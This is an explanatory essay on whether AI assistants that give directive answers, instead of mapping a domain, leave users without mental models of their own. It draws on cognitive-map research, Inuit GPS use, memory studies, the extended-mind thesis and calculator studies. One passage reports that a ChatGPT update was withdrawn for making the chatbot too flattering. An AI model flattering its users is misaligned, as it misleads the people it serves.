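# Directive Answers, Domain Maps and the Loss of Users' Own Mental Models

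## Directions, maps and mental models

An AI assistant can help people with a question in two different ways. A directive answer tells them what to do or believe, with little or nothing about the alternatives or how the subject is structured. A domain map lays out the main options, how they relate, what would favour each and where informed people disagree. The difference resembles the one between a phone's turn-by-turn directions, such as "turn left in 200 metres", and a street map, from which the driver has to work out the turns. Some expect people who rely on directive answers to end up without any understanding of their own. Others think that the loss is small, or that people learn from the answers themselves. Much of the evidence comes from research that predates AI assistants, on how people represent the world in their heads and what changes when a tool takes over part of the work.

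### Mental models and cognitive maps

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how the parts of a domain fit together, which lets them predict, explain and adapt when conditions change. Someone who has only memorised which button to press on a heating system has to call a plumber when one radiator stays cold, because they have no mental model of the system to help them guess the cause.

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold. *Agency, Ownership and the Potential Space* quotes Craik's claim that a creature with such a model can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arise. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts Craik's example of Lord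 Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that an operator turned with a crank. It looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea, but the same inputs gave the same outputs.

Philip Johnson-Laird, author of *Mental Models* (1983), went further than Craik, who had left reasoning out of his account of models and thought it relied on verbal rules. In Johnson-Laird's theory, a model's structure matches that of the situation as far as possible, and people reason by building models of what they have heard and looking for what holds in all of them. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives a simple case in which A is to the left of B and B is to the right of C. The orders A–C–B and C–A–B both fit, so the description doesn't establish where A is relative to C. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that people are faster and more accurate when a description allows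 only one model. They also report that quickly built models leave out what is false in each possibility, which leads nearly everyone to make certain errors with great confidence.

A cognitive map is a mental model of a space. The term comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose 1948 paper "Cognitive maps in rats and men" described rats that had learned one path through a maze to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and offered several others that fanned out. Rats that had only formed a habit should have taken the openings most like the old one, paths 9 and 10. If they had something like a map, they should have known that the food lay ahead and to the right, and taken a path such as number 6. The rats chose path 6, according to a column from the public-radio station WVAS (2013).

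The experiment is now standard in psychology textbooks, but Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, notes that the textbooks have never, as far as Kim knows, mentioned the studies that followed it up. It seems safer to treat the experiment as the origin of the term "cognitive map" than as settled proof of what goes on in a rat's head. The term has since come to cover much more than space. *Agency, Ownership and the Potential Space* describes similar maps of the order of events in time and of the relations between people.

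### Knowing a route and knowing the layout

Route knowledge is knowing the sequence of turns from one place to another. Survey knowledge, also called a cognitive map, is knowing how places lie relative to one another. Both get a driver to work equally well until roadworks close a street on the route. Each instruction in a memorised route applies only where the previous one ended, so a driver who knows only the route has no next step after leaving it. A driver with survey knowledge still knows roughly where the office is and can head for it by other streets.

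Most people have both sets of directions and mental maps. *Rethinking GPS navigation* (Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues, 2021) describes navigating by "a set of directions" and navigating by "a map" as processes that run in parallel. *Redesigning navigational aids using virtual global landmarks to improve spatial knowledge retrieval* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people switch to map-based navigation when something blocks the goal or the route. They can switch only if they have a mental map, and Clemenson and colleagues argue that turn-by-turn guidance does not help people form one because its users make no decisions about the route.

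In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, the mathematics educator Richard Skemp (1976) extended this contrast from towns to school subjects. When Skemp first stayed in an unfamiliar town, he began by learning a few fixed routes, such as from his lodgings to his office and from the office to the refectory. Later he wandered without a destination to build a mental map. Someone who knows only fixed routes is lost after one mistake until they can retrace their steps, while someone with a mental map can plan a new route from almost any starting point and still knows where they are after a wrong turn.

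Skemp thought that pupils learn mathematics in the same two ways. Some learn rules without reasons, which Skemp called instrumental understanding, and others learn both what to do and why, which Skemp called relational understanding. One boy had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the decimal point, multiplying the whole numbers and putting the point back so as to keep the same total number of decimal places. He tried the same method on division and calculated that 4.8 divided by 0.6 was 0.08 instead of 8. The rule had worked for multiplication, but he couldn't tell from the rule alone where it would stop working. Skemp also saw advantages in rules. They are easier to learn, they bring right answers and the pleasure of success sooner, and mathematicians who understand the reasons often use them because they are quick.

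Skemp argued from classrooms and an analogy. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested much the same contrast in an experiment. They taught 40 people ten procedures for operating a panel of switches, buttons and lights, some for when it ran normally and some for when it had faults. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half were first told that the panel controlled the weapons of the starship in *Star Trek* and studied how the components behind it fitted together, then had the same training in the steps. Over three later tests, the people who had learned this model used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote learners.

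The difference was larger when learners could adapt a procedure. Kieras and Bovair had made four of the procedures longer than necessary. A week after training, the people with the model took the available short cut 48% of the time, compared with 16% for the rote learners. Explicitly asking people to look for short cuts did not help the rote learners, whose accuracy fell from 70% to about 60%, while the other group's accuracy barely changed.

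However, learning the model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved only about 760 seconds of training, so the group that learned it spent about six minutes longer overall. On several procedures, the model made no difference. Kieras and Bovair proposed that a model helps only when a person can work out the steps from it, so its relevance matters more than its depth. They gave the telephone as a counterexample to general enthusiasm for models, since almost everyone could dial overseas but very few people knew how the network worked.

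### The same distinction in advice

Directive answers and domain maps are the two ends of a scale, and a single output can contain some of each. A hypothetical loan illustrates what lies between them. A person wants to borrow 200,000 for five years, paying only interest during the term and repaying the principal at the end. The lender offers a fixed rate of 5% or a variable rate, currently 4%. The borrower asks an assistant which to take.

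The directive answer is "fix". A domain map would also show that the variable loan is cheaper unless its rate averages more than 5% over the five years, and that leaving the fixed loan early incurs a fee of 3% of the amount borrowed, or 6,000, while leaving the variable loan early is free.

"Fix" may be good advice. The fixed loan costs 10,000 a year, or 50,000 over five years. If the variable rate stays at 4% for the first year, an average above 5.25% over the other four would make the variable loan cost more. A borrower who expects rates to rise could reasonably pay to avoid that.

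Before signing, however, the borrower learns that a new job will force a sale of the house after two years. Over that time, the fixed loan would cost 20,000 in interest plus the 6,000 fee. A variable loan would cost the same 26,000 only if its rate averaged 6.5%, or 13,000 a year on 200,000. With the rate at 4% in the first year, it would have to average 9% in the second. The advice to fix is now probably bad, but the borrower can't tell that from the word "fix" alone.

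In general, a sale after *t* years, with *t* less than five, spreads the 3% fee over those years and moves the break-even rate to 5% + 3%/*t*:

| House sold after | Total cost of the fixed loan | Variable loan is cheaper if its rate averages below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,000 | 8% |
| 2 years | 26,000 | 6.5% |
| 3 years | 36,000 | 6% |
| 4 years | 46,000 | 5.75% |
| 5 years (full term) | 50,000 | 5% |

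Only a borrower who has the map can redo this calculation. The others can ask the assistant again, and many would, but they need some reason to think that a new job affects a question about interest rates, and knowing that is part of having the map. An answer-first assistant, whose default reply is a directive answer, could supply the missing part and still give a directive: "Fix, unless you might sell within five years, because leaving early costs 3%." That reply is short and sits partway along the scale.

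A domain map is external, so a person can receive one without forming a mental model of their own. A borrower might file an assistant's careful comparison of loans without reading it, or read it closely and forget it within days. Experiments are needed to determine whether people who receive a map form a mental model from it.

### Cognitive offloading and unaided tests

Asking an assistant to choose the loan is cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as the use of physical action to reduce the mental work a task requires, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. *Outsourcing cognition* separates aids that support a person's own effort, such as reminders and notes, from substitutes that replace it, and counts ready-made AI answers among the substitutes. This classification draws on earlier literature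 to propose where to look for harm, but it cannot establish that the harm occurs.

People offload more when a tool is fast and takes few steps to use, according to studies reviewed in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*. Chat assistants have both qualities. Citing earlier work on reminders, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) note in *Get the unbalance right* that people also tend to offload more than a task requires. Heavy use of a tool is therefore poor evidence that its users could not have managed without it.

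Good results with a tool are poor evidence that its users have learned anything. Skemp observed that a stranger watching someone walk from A to B could hardly tell whether the walker was following a fixed route or exploring the town. Similarly, a borrower who picks the right loan on an assistant's advice looks just like one who understands loans. Researchers who want to know what people have learned have to test them without the tool, which is called an unaided test. They also need a comparison group that never had the tool, to see how well people would have done anyway.

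Florean and colleagues compared undergraduates who planned the shortest route between marked places on a series of maps, with or without visual aids (highlighted locations, arrows for the required order and a box for notes). Students with the aids took 146 seconds per map on average, against 236 for a group that worked without them throughout. When the aids were removed, the students who had used them took 267 seconds and the other group took 218, so the first-round times did not predict which group would plan faster unaided.

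Times varied widely within each group. The whole session took most students about 50 minutes, which is too short for a skill to decline. Florean and colleagues think that the aids let students solve the maps largely by eye, and that these students then struggled to switch to a slower method that relies on memory. Their earlier experiment, in which some students could mark up a paper map with a pen, is consistent with this. Students who lost the pen took around 70 seconds longer per map, while those who gained it were only about 30 seconds faster. This imbalance did not appear among students with strong spatial working memory, the capacity to hold positions in mind.

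A test taken without the tool measures learning. The value of that learning depends on whether the person will ever have to act without the tool or judge whether the tool is right.

### Three possible harms

The worry about directive answers covers three different harms, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

The mildest harm is failing to acquire a mental model. The borrower who is told to fix the rate knew nothing about mortgages beforehand and knows nothing afterwards, so no ability has declined. To detect this harm, researchers can give beginners different kinds of help and then compare how they do on a test without help. The size of the harm depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Someone who would have spent an evening comparing loans loses more than someone who would have taken a broker's word for it and learned very little.

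Losing a mental model one already has is deskilling, the decline of an existing skill. A mortgage adviser who compared loans by hand for years but now passes on an assistant's recommendation may gradually stop noticing exit fees. Experiments on beginners cannot detect this decline, because beginners do not yet have the skill. Researchers have to test the same experienced people without the tool, both before they start using it and after they have grown used to it.

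The most serious possible harm is that people lose the general ability to build mental models. Even in subjects where they had never consulted an assistant, they would be worse than they once were at working out the parts of something new and how those parts depend on each other. This harm is also the hardest to demonstrate. Researchers would have to test long-term users on unfamiliar material, and a poor score would not show whether offloading had weakened their ability or weaker ability had led them to offload. Florean and colleagues list lower ability and lower confidence among the likely reasons people offload, and they describe concerns about the long-term effects of offloading as mainly speculative so far.

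## The case that direct answers leave people without understanding

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. In *AI Is Not Your Friend*, an essay in *The Atlantic* that May, Caulfield (2025) argued that reducing the flattery would not solve the bigger problem that chatbots offered opinions of their own at all.

Mike Caulfield, a researcher on digital literacy, proposed the rule "no answers from nowhere". Under this rule, an assistant would report what identifiable people have thought, link to where they said it, and separate what informed people agree on from what they still dispute. If someone asked it to judge a haiku, it would explain how a formalist and someone from an experimental tradition might each see the poem, with links to examples of both. Someone with a business idea would get the objections an investor would probably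 raise and past cases where investors were wrong.

Early chatbots produced what Caulfield calls "information smoothies", blends of other people's knowledge that nobody could trace to a source. Newer systems search the web and cite what they find, so he thinks developers could now build something closer to a map of what people know and believe.

Caulfield, too, compares such an assistant to a paper map and today's chatbots to turn-by-turn guidance. He writes that many people still don't understand a city's geography years after moving there. He accepts that this may be a fair trade for drivers, since reading a paper map in traffic is dangerous, but he sees no such excuse for taking in the world's knowledge through a single opinion.

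Caulfield gives no data for the remark about new residents, and much of the essay is about flattery and false authority, which can do harm without reducing anyone's understanding. The claim that people lose understanding therefore needs other support.

### GPS in Igloolik

Several writers find that support in the Canadian Arctic. *Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005) studies Inuit hunters who had begun to use GPS in Igloolik, a small island community surrounded by sea ice for much of the year. An earlier version of the study, with long interview extracts, is a chapter of Aporta's doctoral thesis, *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003).

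The land around Igloolik has few prominent landmarks, and hunters there usually travelled without maps or compasses. They had words for 16 bearings, defined by four winds. Because the wind can shift without a traveller noticing, they steered mainly by snowdrifts that the prevailing west-north-west wind had shaped. They also read tides, currents, stars and the movements of animals. Boys learned all this over years of travelling with experienced hunters, who quizzed them during tea breaks on where places lay.

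GPS receivers arrived in the mid-1990s, and by 1998 about forty hunters owned one. A hunter could store the position of a cabin and follow an arrow back to it, even in thick fog, when experienced hunters would have stopped and waited. Receivers also saved fuel on walrus hunts, because boats could return to camp in a straight line.

At a meeting in March 2001, Igloolik's elders told Aporta that they admired the device but worried that it could break, that younger people who relied on it would not learn what the elders had learned, and that inexperienced hunters might follow its straight course onto thin ice.

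Louis Alianakuluk, an elder who did not use GPS, described a search party that came close to that last danger. A traveller was overdue between Igloolik and Hall Beach, and the searchers set out in a blizzard behind a man with a GPS receiver, who headed straight for where they hoped to find the traveller. Alianakuluk realised that the straight line would take them into pressure ridges, where colliding ice has piled up, and possibly on to the floe edge, where the ice meets open water. He caught up with the leader, took over and made a detour, steering by the snowdrifts, and the party reached its destination.

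The position stored in the receiver was correct, but the most direct course to it crossed dangerous ice, and only someone who knew that ice could tell the course was a bad one.

This is one man's account of an event that supported a view he already held, and nobody can know what would have happened on the direct course. Other stories in Aporta's thesis are more favorable to GPS. One young man searched for hours for a broken-down snowmobile using his father's spoken directions, which included place names and wind directions, without finding it. The next day he went straight to it with a map that Aporta had printed from GPS data. On a foggy walrus hunt, an elder's judgment of where Igloolik lay matched the GPS receiver's reading, but he followed the coast because he expected floating ice on the direct course. George Qulaut, who was driving the boat, concluded that the elder and the receiver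 had both been right.

It is also hard to tell how much of the loss GPS caused. Inuit families had been moving into permanent settlements since 1959. Children spent their days at school, adults with jobs hunted at weekends, and snowmobiles had replaced the slow, quiet dog sleds on which hunters used to teach. In the thesis, Aporta and Higgs describe GPS partly as a remedy for the loss of knowledge that these changes had already caused. They write that calling GPS users less engaged with their surroundings would be an oversimplification, and they decline to judge how much the loss matters.

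They make the narrower claim that older instruments such as the sextant and the compass still required a good understanding of land and sky, whereas GPS makes that understanding optional. They draw on the philosopher Albert Borgmann's argument that modern devices deliver a result without showing how they produce it. O'Connor's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* illustrates Borgmann's idea with the thermostat, which lets people heat a house without gathering fuel.

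The unsigned McGill University commentary *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)* treats advice to keep GPS secondary to Inuit methods as romantic and of little use to people in a harsh environment. That may be a fair reply to Borgmann, but Alianakuluk was worried about the searchers' safety.

### Why a ready answer might teach so little

Tim Requarth's *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, published in The Third Hemisphere, extends the lesson of Igloolik to AI assistants, citing Dahmani and Bohbot's study of drivers and Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers. Requarth compares a cyclist with a train passenger, who arrives without effort but no fitter than before, and objects to judging tools only by whether people arrive. That objection is a value judgment, which no experiment could prove or refute. The rest of the argument is a chain of claims about how people learn,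 each of which could turn out to be false.

A person who gets a ready answer doesn't need to attempt the problem. Attempting it would have fixed the material in their memory and linked it to other things they know. But the task succeeds anyway, so they don't notice that anything is missing and have no reason to do things differently next time.

The first link holds only for people who would otherwise have tried to work out the answer themselves, so it doesn't apply to a borrower who would have phoned a broker.

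Psychologists have tested the second link for decades. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 students 100 pairs of words. One group read pairs such as "rapid" and "fast". The other saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to produce a synonym that began with it. Other pairs called for opposites, rhymes, associated words or members of the same category. Everyone said both words aloud, and the second group nearly always produced the intended word, so both groups had almost the same list.

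The students then saw each second word alongside two new ones and had to pick it out. Those who had produced the words themselves recognised significantly more of them and were more confident in their correct choices. This advantage, called the generation effect, appeared in all five of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, whether or not students knew a test was coming.

The readers had learned something too. The two groups together chose correctly about 77% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Even if the students who generated words had made no mistakes, the readers would still have averaged about 54%. The claim in The Third Hemisphere that being handed an answer "builds nothing" is therefore too strong.

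Later researchers confirmed the generation effect many times but also found limits. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded that experiments in which the same people both read and generate words exaggerate its size, though Slamecka and Graf's first experiment avoided this by using separate groups. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) describe generation as often helpful, with important exceptions. For example, according to research quoted in Matuschak's *Generation effect*, people who generate a whole list and then recall it in any order often do no better than people who read it, and sometimes do worse, because producing each word disrupts their memory for the list's order.

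A more serious gap in the argument about AI is that remembering a word is very different from having a mental model. In one experiment, Slamecka and Graf used rhyming pairs and tested recognition of both words. Students who had generated the second word recognised it better, but they were no better at recognising the first word, which had prompted it. The benefit was broader when students had to recall a word from its partner, but even that involves only a single link between two words. A mental model of mortgages consists of many links, such as the one between a new job and an exit fee.

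### Doing well now and remembering later

In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), Elizabeth and Robert Bjork present a theory that covers more than word lists and distinguishes two strengths of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, and it depends heavily on recent exposure and cues in the situation. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is entrenched and how well it connects with related knowledge. In their theory, present performance depends entirely on retrieval strength, while storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning. Their *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction* (2023) traces similar distinctions back to Clark Hull in 1943 and William Estes in 1955.

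A borrower who has just read "fix, because leaving early costs 3%" can repeat it perfectly. That shows high retrieval strength, but it is weak evidence of what the borrower will remember when choosing their next mortgage.

The Bjorks argue that the conditions that raise retrieval strength fastest are not the ones that build the most storage strength. They cite an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which students learned formulas for the volumes of solids. Some practised one kind of solid at a time and others practised them in a mixed order. A week later, the students who had mixed their practice solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for the others. Unlike a test of word lists, this one required students to apply what they had learned. However, both groups worked the practice problems themselves, so the result bears only indirectly on people who receive finished answers.

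Bjork and Bjork write that when you look up or are told something you could have generated from what you already knew, you "rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". They add that difficulties help only learners with enough background to overcome them. An accountant who asks an assistant for a formula she half remembers gives up useful practice. A first-time borrower who has never heard of exit fees could not have generated the warning about them, and might have learned nothing by trying. On the Bjorks' account, the loss should therefore be clearest among people who already know part of the subject, and an explanation may be a better start for complete beginners.

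They also provide the best evidence that people fail to notice the gap. In one experiment, people learned three keystroke patterns and then predicted how well they would do the next day. Those who had practised one pattern at a time were markedly overconfident, while those who had mixed the patterns predicted their scores quite closely. In another, people studied the styles of 12 painters, either one painter at a time or mixed. Most did better with the mixed paintings, yet even after the test most believed they had learned more from seeing one painter at a time.

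These people misjudged the value of their own practice, whereas someone who receives an answer from an assistant knows that the assistant produced it and may be quite aware of having learned little. The last step in the argument therefore needs its own study, in which people who have used an assistant predict their scores on an unaided test and then take it.

### What the chat format hides

A person who does want to learn from an answer may find little in it to work with. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, blame the chat format. They argue that a chatbot collapses the intermediate steps of a task into a single reply, while older software left those steps open to inspection. The formulas in a spreadsheet make its assumptions explicit, programmers have to spell out what they want, and people who use a search engine have to compare and combine the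 sources it returns.

With a spreadsheet of the two loans, a borrower could change the sale date and see how the break-even rate moves, which they can't do with the one-word answer "fix".

A single reply also doesn't show what it leaves out. Search results usually show a range of sources, but Ghosh and colleagues argue that a chatbot's selection looks like an objective answer, and that users who want other views have to think to ask for them. Asking a second chatbot may not help much. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which models from several companies, when asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of the same two answers.

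They are less hopeful than Caulfield about citations. He thinks links to sources help make a better assistant possible, but they think references can make users feel that the checking is already done, even when a reply misattributes a claim. Researchers could study this disagreement by recording how often people open the links and whether those who do catch more errors.

People may not have inspected the steps that older software let them see, which weakens the comparison with chat. Someone can use a colleague's spreadsheet without reading any of the formulas, or click only on the first search result. If most people did that, they have lost less understanding in the move to chat than the argument implies. AI also doesn't have to take the form of a single reply. A chatbot can build the spreadsheet if the borrower asks for one, and Ghosh and colleagues themselves mention Google's NotebookLM,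 which works from documents the user supplies and cites them.

Researchers who make this case expect people who rely on chatbots to lose skill gradually, but they acknowledge that the long-term effects remain to be studied. Researchers at the main AI conferences have paid the question little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of roughly 18,000 papers from 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them about deskilling. Most of the relevant experiments come from psychology, education and medicine.

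## The case that direct answers cost little or even teach

Defenders of direct answers can accept that people fail to form a mental model and still argue that they lose little, since someone with a reliable source at hand may not need the same knowledge in their head. They can also argue that answers teach, and that many people who get one from an assistant would otherwise have given up or never asked.

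### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that some of a person's thinking happens outside the skull. They began with Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their heads, but about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to select the button. They often turn it on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers reasoned that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens on a screen.

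They then made the same argument about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because he uses the notebook just as she uses her memory.

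Clark and Chalmers's claim depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They thought the first three conditions were crucial but the last was open to argument.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing people without their usual aids can be unfair. They wrote that removing the external part lowers a system's competence "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". Few people would test whether Otto can get to a museum by taking away his notebook. Clark and Chalmers accepted that Otto might lose the notebook, but sleep and drink interrupt Inga's memory too, and they required only that the information generally be there when needed.

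Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that AI systems can in principle become part of a person's thinking, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", or habits that keep delegation from degrading their own minds. New Scientist reports that he considers extending the mind neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people who do it with online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable. Otto can ask Inga if he loses his notebook, but an outage of a popular assistant may also affect the people its users would turn to for help.

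*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) also suggests that a system people use repeatedly to develop ideas may be taking part in their thinking rather than replacing it. It treats whether the system is a helpful extension or a harmful dependency as a question of evidence, which users are often uniquely placed to provide. Users can say whether an assistant helps them work. But people in the Bjorks' experiments misjudged how much they had learned, so users' reports are weaker evidence of what they would know without the assistant.

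Handing over one part of a task might also free attention for learning the rest. *This is not the way* (Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg, 2025) tested this with students who walked set routes through a virtual campus on a treadmill and tried to learn where eight buildings lay. Of the 56 students who completed the pointing test, 29 had a compass throughout, so they didn't need to keep track of north. Their pointing was off by 41 degrees on average, compared with 39 degrees for those without a compass and 90 degrees for guessing. The data were about three times as likely if the compass made no difference as if it did. The compass didn't clearly harm learning either, but it showed only north, not where to turn.

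### Understanding that people never had

Most people have never understood most of what they rely on. They divide up knowledge, so each person understands a little and depends on others for the rest. Matuschak points out in *What kinds of learning will be valuable* that scholars have long kept some knowledge in their heads and some in personal libraries, and have relied on people around them for some, though asking had its drawbacks. An AI might be another such source, with different drawbacks.

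Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how shallow ordinary understanding can be. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Their initial overconfidence, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was greater for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers also found the illusion in experts and children.

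People used zips successfully without understanding them, so they apparently lost little. Often people don't want to know how something works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. That person wants instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would be unhelpful. *AI as IA* (2025) makes a similar point about advice, noting that life demands many decisions that people may not value making for themselves.

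However, the illusion also weakens this defence, because people who think they understand a loan have no reason to ask about it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may partly believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier.

Dividing the labour also works only if somebody understands each thing. A borrower doesn't need to know about exit fees if a mortgage adviser does. But if the adviser is also passing on an assistant's answers, neither of them knows about the fees. Matuschak asks how people who had outsourced all knowing could develop judgment, and worries that they would lose the power to shape their tools and society by their own values.

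### School calculators

Calculators are a well-studied precedent, and their critics also feared that pupils would lose basic skills. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies from 1969 to 1982. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 more from 1984 to 2000. Most of these studies compared classes that used calculators with classes taught by equivalent methods without them. Some researchers let the calculator group use calculators on the test, and others tested that group unaided.

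Hembree and Dessart found that students of average ability who had used calculators did better at both computation and problem solving on paper. Students of low or high ability did no better or worse. The exception was fourth grade (usually ages nine to ten), where calculators harmed computation on paper.

Ellington's results were also mostly reassuring. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) small and 0.8 SD large. In computation tests done on paper, low-ability students who had used calculators scored 0.30 SD higher than similar students who had not. Mixed-ability classes scored 0.08 SD higher, too little to distinguish from no effect. Problem-solving scores on paper tests improved by 0.12 SD across all students.

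The benefits in computation were larger when students kept their calculators for the test, at 0.51 SD for low-ability students and 0.32 SD for mixed-ability classes. Those figures partly measure what the calculator could do, because the comparison group had no calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as showing that calculators improved students' skills, but does not separate tests taken with calculators from those taken without.

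A few of Ellington's results were less favourable. Students who had learned with graphing calculators scored 0.27 SD lower in computation on paper, though two more studies finding no effect would have made that result statistically insignificant. Only four results covered how well students retained operational skills when tested later on paper, and none covered whether they could transfer skills to other areas of mathematics without a calculator. The four retention results averaged 0.14 SD in favour of students who had never used calculators, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The precedent is therefore much stronger evidence about students' skills soon after a course than about how well they retain them.

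Ellington recommended calculators in all school mathematics classes, but only for experiment and recreation up to the second grade. Tes reported that a later review for two British education charities found that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic, but advised against daily use in primary schools.

All these pupils still had a mathematics teacher. The calculator did the arithmetic, but pupils usually had to decide which calculation to do. A pupil who gives a word problem to an AI assistant can hand over that decision too. Margondai and colleagues think this may make generative AI different from earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, though they call this a hypothesis with limited support so far. Calculator research gives some reason to expect little harm from an assistant used alongside good teaching, but much less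 reason to expect this when the assistant replaces the teaching.

### Answers as lessons

Users can also learn from a direct answer by following up on it. A borrower who is told about an exit fee can ask why lenders charge it, see how a different sale date changes the answer, or request a practice question. According to the Bjorks, beginners may know too little to benefit from producing answers themselves (the generation effect) anyway.

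Many people who ask an assistant about a subject might never have studied it otherwise. Suppose that, without an assistant, 20 out of 100 borrowers would have studied the loans carefully and scored 60 on a mortgage test. The other 80 would have signed whatever the bank offered and scored 10. The average would be 20. Now suppose that all 100 ask an assistant instead, read its short explanation and score 20. The average hasn't changed, but 80 people have doubled their scores and 20 have lost two-thirds of theirs.

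These invented numbers show how both sides could be right about different people. An experiment that compares an assistant with careful study would show harm, and one that compares it with no help would show a benefit. The whole group could also be worse off even if the average doesn't change, because nobody in the example understands mortgages well any more, so the 80 can no longer ask a well-informed friend.

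Defenders can add that the harm comes from how people use an assistant, since people could use the same system in very different ways. *Doom Researching* describes researchers who use AI to find a reference or convert a unit and keep the intellectual judgment for themselves. Others have it summarise the literature so they don't have to read it, or let it decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

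Calculator research offers weak support for this view. Ellington found that students scored 0.71 SD higher on average in problem solving when their teachers used calculators with materials designed for calculator use. But that average came from only seven results in a few studies, and the students had calculators during the test. The comparison classes also had ordinary lessons, so the new materials might explain the whole difference.

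How people use a tool depends on how it works. In *The AI extended student mind*, a philosophy lecturer recounts that first-year students who had studied Clark and Chalmers called ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds. Prospective students complained that teachers who banned it were making education needlessly hard. The lecturer replies that ChatGPT often removes the struggle when it could support students through it, and that some deliberate inefficiency makes education meaningful.

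Those students could have asked ChatGPT for hints. But if most people accept the first full answer they get, being able to ask for hints does little for them, and the developers who made full answers the default share the responsibility. *AI as IA* discusses an alternative from Lara and Deckers, a "Socratic" moral adviser that would prompt users to work out sounder opinions themselves.

### Conclusions that may be wrong

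Otto's notebook contains only what Otto put there. An assistant that recommends fixing the rate gives the borrower a conclusion that the borrower has never considered. This fails the condition that the user must have accepted the information in the past, but Clark and Chalmers were unsure that they needed that condition. Their Tetris example also goes beyond stored facts, since the button carries out a step in the player's reasoning. Their argument can therefore cover some tools that supply conclusions.

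The condition that Otto consults his notebook whenever it is relevant is harder to meet. Otto knows he needs an address to get to a museum, but the borrower with a new job may not think to ask about the loan again. Clark and Chalmers doubted that a guidebook Otto used only once would give him a standing belief. They thought the internet probably wouldn't either, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That description fits more people now than it did in 1998. An assistant that knew about both the job and the loan could also mention the exit fee without being asked, and the borrower would then avoid the mistake without having understood anything.

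Clark and Chalmers imagined a Twin Otto who had mistakenly written that the museum was on 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and on their account he believes that the museum is there. A wrong entry can still be a belief, just as a wrong memory of Inga's can. But their account only covers what counts as part of a mind, not whether it is wise to rely on it. Twin Otto will discover his mistake when he finds no museum, whereas the borrower may not discover the exit fee until the house is sold.

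Margondai and colleagues see a conflict between automatic acceptance and AI that makes mistakes. Users who accept every answer, as Otto accepts what is in his notebook, also accept the errors. But if they check the answers, the assistant no longer meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of the user's mind, and is "consulted, not extended". Their evidence of overconfident AI comes from models tested in 2024 and 2025, but the conflict remains for any assistant that is sometimes wrong and doesn't reliably indicate when.

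Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice with probability *p*, the bad advice costs *L*, and a person who understands the subject would catch it with probability *d*. That understanding then saves an average of *p* × *d* × *L* per decision. For a borrower who sells after two years, a fixed loan costs 10,000 more than a variable one if the variable rate stays at 4%. If 2% of answers led to such a loss and an informed borrower would catch half of them, understanding the loan would save 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 100. Many borrowers would give up that saving to avoid spending an evening learning about the loan. For an adviser who approves 500 such loans a year, the same understanding would save 50,000 a year.

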